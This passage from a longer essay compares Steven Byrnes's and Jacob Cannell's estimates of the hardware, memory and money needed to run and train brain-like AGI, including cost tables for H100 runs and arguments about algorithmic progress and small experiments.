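3. The parts of the cortex that hold this kind of knowledge make up about 10% of it, so the whole cortex holds about 10 gigabytes.

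A person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate 10 gigabytes, which Byrnes thinks is already rather high. An RTX 4090 could hold all of this and read through it 100 times a second. Byrnes adds that people probably use only a small part of their memory for any one thought, since they often need a hint to remember something.

One estimate gives a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming PC of early 2023 could run a human-level AI at human speed, where human-level means able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. The estimate assumes that people have known how to build such an AI for about three years and have spent that time making it efficient, so it doesn't apply to the first such system.

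### Training on the same machine

Byrnes's 2025 post *Foom & Doom 1* extends the claim from running such a system to training it. His main evidence is the cortex, which he regards as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out nearly random and learns everything else. Its design must also be simple enough to fit in the human genome. Since no theory of the cortex can yet reproduce what it does, he concludes that a powerful learning algorithm, a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", remains undiscovered.

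Raising a child to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of that engineer's work. For AI systems, Byrnes cites an estimate that the ratio of training computation to a year's use might be several hundred million. If the human ratio also held for a human-level AI, a machine that could run it could also train it, though a single gaming GPU working at human speed would take 20 years.

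Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten H100s and finish training in a couple of weeks. He also guesses that training would take a thousandth of the computation used for language models in 2022, or 2 × 10²² operations based on his figure for GPT-4. Ten H100s running at full matrix speed could do that in 23 days, so the two guesses roughly agree. But most of the brain-like methods described so far don't run at that speed.

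The cortex shows that some learning algorithm reaches human ability with 10¹⁴ synapses and about 20 years of experience, but that algorithm may not run efficiently on a GPU, because the brain keeps memory and computation in the same place.

### Cannell's reply

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI hardware, read a draft of the 2023 post and replied to the published version. He accepts the figure of 10¹⁴ synapse crossings a second but not the comparison with a GPU's quoted speed, which the GPU reaches only in dense matrix multiplication.

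A GPU running the brain as a dense network would have to include the connections that don't exist. Cannell says the cortex is at least ten times sparser than a dense network, even locally, so the weight table would have 10¹⁵ entries. At 100 steps a second, that is 10¹⁷ operations a second, a thousand times Byrnes's figure.

The other estimate is based on bandwidth. One brain has one input at a time, so a GPU running it has nothing to batch. Cannell reckons that the chip must therefore fetch about one byte per operation, or 10¹⁴ bytes a second. An RTX 4090 fetches 10¹² bytes a second, so running one brain would take about 100 of them.

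Carlsmith's summary for Open Philanthropy cites a similar estimate made by a different method. AI Impacts, a research group, estimated how many connections the brain's signals cross per second. Eight leading supercomputers do about 500 to 600 arithmetic operations for every connection they can follow in a large network, so one that matched the brain's rate would do 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. But the summary also cites Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised the foundation. He found the brain's communication no better than that of a V100 GPU, which suggests 10¹⁴ operations a second or less. Carlsmith hadn't checked either estimate.

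Cannell also rejects the idea that 10 gigabytes of knowledge needs only 10 gigabytes of memory, because storing knowledge more compactly makes it slower to use. For example, some programs store a three-dimensional scene as a small neural network and have to use every weight to look up a single point. A program that stores the same scene in a large index takes much more memory but finds the point in a few steps. Cannell thinks the brain is like the index, and that compressing it would greatly increase the computation it needs.

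### Byrnes's answer and his corrections

Byrnes answered that if the brain's extra synapses saved computation, the brain should do more thinking per operation than GPT-3. He compared one forward and backward pass through GPT-3, which he put at 3 × 10¹¹ operations, with 0.3 seconds of work by the 10% of the cortex that deals with language and ideas. If the whole cortex performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, that part performs 3 × 10¹² in 0.3 seconds, so GPT-3 seemed ten times as efficient as the brain.

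Cannell replied that the brain probably does nearer 10¹³ operations a second and that GPT-3's two passes take about 8 × 10¹¹, so the brain and GPT-3 are about even. Both calculations treat a pass through GPT-3 as equivalent to 0.3 seconds of human thought, which is little more than a guess, and neither shows that one side is wrong.

Cannell's point about data has more support. He estimates that the brain's language areas learn from nearly a thousand times less text than GPT-3 did, which he attributes to their having many more connections. Needing less text could be an advantage for brain-like methods, but it would come from the large memory that Byrnes hopes to do without.

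They also disagreed about electricity, where Byrnes is probably right. A chip that used 1,000 times as much power as the brain's 20 watts would cost about $2 an hour to run at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than the minimum wage where he lives. A brain-like system can therefore use far more energy than the brain and still be worth running.

In June 2024, Byrnes added two corrections to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. A commenter had pointed out that Kim Peek, a man with an extraordinary memory, had reportedly memorized about 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that storing these books alone would take about 3 gigabytes, and raised his limit for the brain from 10 gigabytes to 100. He also admitted that he had confused the information a brain has stored with the capacity it needs to learn. A learner may have to track a huge number of possible explanations,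 nearly all of them wrong, in case enough evidence builds up for one of them to matter.

He kept his headline probabilities because he already had room for error, and because he guessed that this tracking takes up less than 1% of the brain's activity. The first correction looks more serious for the gaming PC than he allows. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, enough for 10 gigabytes of knowledge but less than a quarter of 100. Two H100s could hold all 100 gigabytes, so the correction costs very little money. But an average gamer's PC would have to keep most of the knowledge in slower memory.

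### Simulating neurons or running their algorithm

Much of the disagreement between Cannell and Byrnes arises because their estimates are for different programs. Cannell's figures are for a program that has something like a synapse for every synapse in the brain, while Byrnes's are for one that learns the way the brain does but has its own internal design.

Running an algorithm directly can take far less computation than simulating the hardware that runs it. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, or it can get the same answer with vastly more work by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator as the calculator multiplies them. Byrnes's best example is the Super Nintendo, a 1990 game console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to reproduce it perfectly on a 3-gigahertz PC, which had a thousand times the clock speed. But 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s could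 already play the same games well enough, with occasional glitches. Giving up perfect accuracy reduced the required clock speed by a factor of about 120.

The cortex may offer similar savings. Byrnes suggests that a minicolumn, a group of about 100 neurons, could do a single job that a program handles in a few steps. In some theories, the brain represents an idea by a random set of active neurons, and a program could use a serial number instead.

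If an RTX 4090 has to fetch each two-byte weight from memory every time it uses it, it does about 10¹² operations a second, a hundredth of the 10¹⁴ that Byrnes allows for. It can make up the difference if it uses each weight about 100 times per fetch, as in convolutional networks, or if the algorithm needs 100 times fewer operations than the neurons do, a factor Byrnes states without justification. One gaming GPU is therefore enough if Byrnes's factor is about right. Otherwise the answer is nearer to Cannell's 100 GPUs.

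Nobody can check Byrnes's saving yet, because nobody knows the brain's learning algorithm. The saving would look more realistic if a program could match the learning of small parts of the brain that researchers do understand, using far less computation than a neuron-by-neuron model.

### The price of a human lifetime

Even on the pessimistic figures, the computation in a human lifetime is cheap by the AI industry's standards. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* put it at perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations and estimated that doing them in 2025 would cost about $200,000. That many operations would take about ten years at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 95 years at Byrnes's 10¹⁴. The price is about right if H100s run at full speed on matrix operations and rent for $2.40 an hour. At October's rent of $2.74, it is about $230,000. The commenter expected the price to fall to $30,000 within five years,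 but rents have risen since.

A brain-like method wouldn't run at the full speed of matrix multiplication. A 100-fold slowdown would raise the price of a run to $20 million, and a 1,000-fold slowdown to $200 million. Flourish's $500 million would pay for a couple of runs even at the higher price.

The memory traffic gives an independent check. Twenty years at 10¹⁴ crossings a second come to 6.3 × 10²² crossings. An H100 fetches 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so the cost at October's rent depends on how many bytes each crossing takes:

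| Bytes per crossing | Cost of 20 years |
|---|---|
| 1 (Cannell's estimate) | $14 million |
| 6 (a weight and its index) | $86 million |
| 32 (a whole memory line) | $460 million |

This estimate is close to the range calculated from the penalties. It leaves out writing changed weights back to memory, updating each neuron's state and sending spikes between chips, so a real simulation would probably cost several times as much. But it also assumes that the simulation copies every synapse. If Byrnes's estimate of a 100-fold saving is right, the top figure drops to under $5 million.

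Memory size matters more for time than for cost. At one byte each, 10¹⁴ synapses take up 100 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 1,250 H100s. At six bytes per crossing, those GPUs would run the brain about seven times as fast as real time and get through 20 years of experience in about three. Three years is a long time to wait to find out whether a learning rule works. Finishing in three months would take about 14,000 GPUs, which costs the same in total but is much harder for a small company to arrange.

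Both ranges assume that the first attempt succeeds and that it learns as efficiently as a person. Another comment on the post suggests that an early version might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime. The table varies these assumptions, starting from the $200,000 lifetime:

| | Penalty of 100 | Penalty of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One run | $20 million | $200 million |
| Ten runs | $200 million | $2 billion |
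| One run that needs 10 lifetimes | $200 million | $2 billion |
| Ten such runs | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| One run that needs 1,000 lifetimes | $20 billion | $200 billion |

Flourish could afford four of the ten entries. The four largest data-center builders could probably afford all but the last, since $20 billion is about ten days of their planned spending for 2026. The last row may count the poor fit to the hardware twice, because the commenter's 1,000 might already include it. In that case the price is $200 million.

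The number of runs is easier to control than the other assumptions. A team that stops a bad run after 1% of the training loses only 1% of the money. Language-model developers work this way, testing ideas on small models first. This approach fails if a brain-like system performs badly for most of its training and improves only late.

### Why nobody has found it yet

One objection is that if such an algorithm existed and were worth a fortune, somebody should have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable inventions rarely arrive years after they become possible, but he offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and the torpedo bat, a baseball bat with a new shape that became popular in 2025. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture with a longstanding $1 million prize for a proof. The proof could turn out to be simple, since many proofs that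 took a long time to discover look obvious afterward.

The objection is strongest against Byrnes's own estimate that one gaming GPU is enough, because a very large number of people have had that hardware for years. About 130,000 RTX 4090s had sold by early 2023. If all of these people missed the algorithm, it must be hard to find. If a run instead costs $200 million, the failure is less surprising, because until recently almost nobody who wanted to try could afford it.

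If Byrnes is right about the cost, the hardware lottery can't be what has held back brain-like AGI, because the cheapest suitable chip has been on sale since 2022. Unsuitable hardware is a much better explanation if Cannell is right.

Byrnes says the search for how the cortex works has gone on for decades and cost billions of dollars. Researchers need time and salaries as well as computing, but given that history, a shortage of money or attention probably isn't what held the search back. Byrnes thinks the missing piece is an idea, and that more GPUs would help only by letting people test more ideas.

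### How good the first version would be

A comment on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that a brain-like method would start out bad, as new technology usually does. The first useful version would probably be inefficient and run on a large cluster, perhaps combined with a language model, more than a year before anyone could do the same on a gaming GPU. Recurrent networks came back in roughly this way, alongside attention.

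Byrnes thinks a brain-like method will go unnoticed at first, because a method that does nothing language models can't do will attract little money or interest. He expects that by the time it does something new, most of the work will be done, and reaching an AI far more capable than people will take 0 to 30 more person-years of research. If researchers get stuck, they can look for tricks in roughly 100,000 papers on how the brain works.

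One commenter disagrees because evolution can only build on changes that are useful by themselves. The brain's algorithm should therefore consist of many innovations that each help a little, and researchers would probably find them one at a time. Another replies that the gains needn't come gradually for people who copy a finished machine. Someone who copies a modern steam engine part by part might see nothing work until the last part is in place, even though the engine evolved gradually.

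An inefficient version's rate of improvement is easier to estimate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the training computation needed to reach the same capability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), another post by Byrnes, collects three estimates that this computation halves every six to eight months for language models. At that rate, a method that started 1,000 times less efficient than the brain would need ten halvings, or five to seven years, to catch up.

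A team can progress much faster when it is trying to match what somebody else has already done. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, gives an expected improvement of about 20-fold over a year, with a very wide range of 2 to 200. At 20-fold a year, the gap would close in a little over two years. But the first team to build a brain-like system would have only the brain to copy, and it can only partly work out the brain's design.

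All of these rates come from language models, which thousands of people work on. A new method would start with far fewer people but probably more easy improvements, so it is hard to say whether it would improve faster or slower.

Progress in language models also raises the break-even gain for ordinary jobs that both methods can do. If language models become three times as efficient every year, a gain that would be enough today would have to be about 240 times as large in five years. This also supports Byrnes's focus on general AI, because a brain-like method has a much better chance of succeeding at something language models can't do than of doing the same thing more efficiently.

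### Whether small experiments can find it

The cost of a full run matters less if researchers can recognize a good method in a small one. If a full run costs $20 million and a method's advantage shows up in runs that cost 1% as much, a startup with $50 million for experiments can test 250 methods. If the advantage shows up only in full runs, the startup can test two.

Recent work on language models suggests that large experiments matter a lot. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that the innovations behind most of the past decade's gains in training efficiency save more computation as models get bigger. Most of the innovations the team tested gave small gains that did not depend on model size, and together these gains came to less than a factor of ten. The team suggests that the decade's progress may largely be the result of growing budgets rather than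 a long run of clever ideas, since the innovations behind most of it were worth little until models were large enough.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that if many algorithmic improvements appear only at scale, this is moderate evidence that trying to slow algorithmic progress won't work while computing power keeps growing. Scale dependence would also be a problem for a startup developing brain-like algorithms, because the best idea may look mediocre in every experiment the startup can afford.

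Byrnes doesn't think this applies to his argument. In a July 2026 addition to *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that language models have gone through a long series of improvements partly because they depend on huge amounts of data and computing, which brain-like AGI wouldn't. This fits the rest of his view, but it assumes that a brain-like method would need so little data and computing, which is the point in dispute.

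Animals could provide better evidence. One commenter suggests that rat brains may already contain all the fundamental insights, and that much of evolution's later work went into things like supplying a larger brain with more blood. A researcher can enlarge a model by changing one number and buying more GPUs. If the commenter is right, a method that learned as flexibly as a rat would be worth testing at a larger size, and finding it would take a small fraction of the computing in the tables above. If the important differences appear only in brains as large as ours, small experiments would miss them, and the search would take many times as much computing as the final run.
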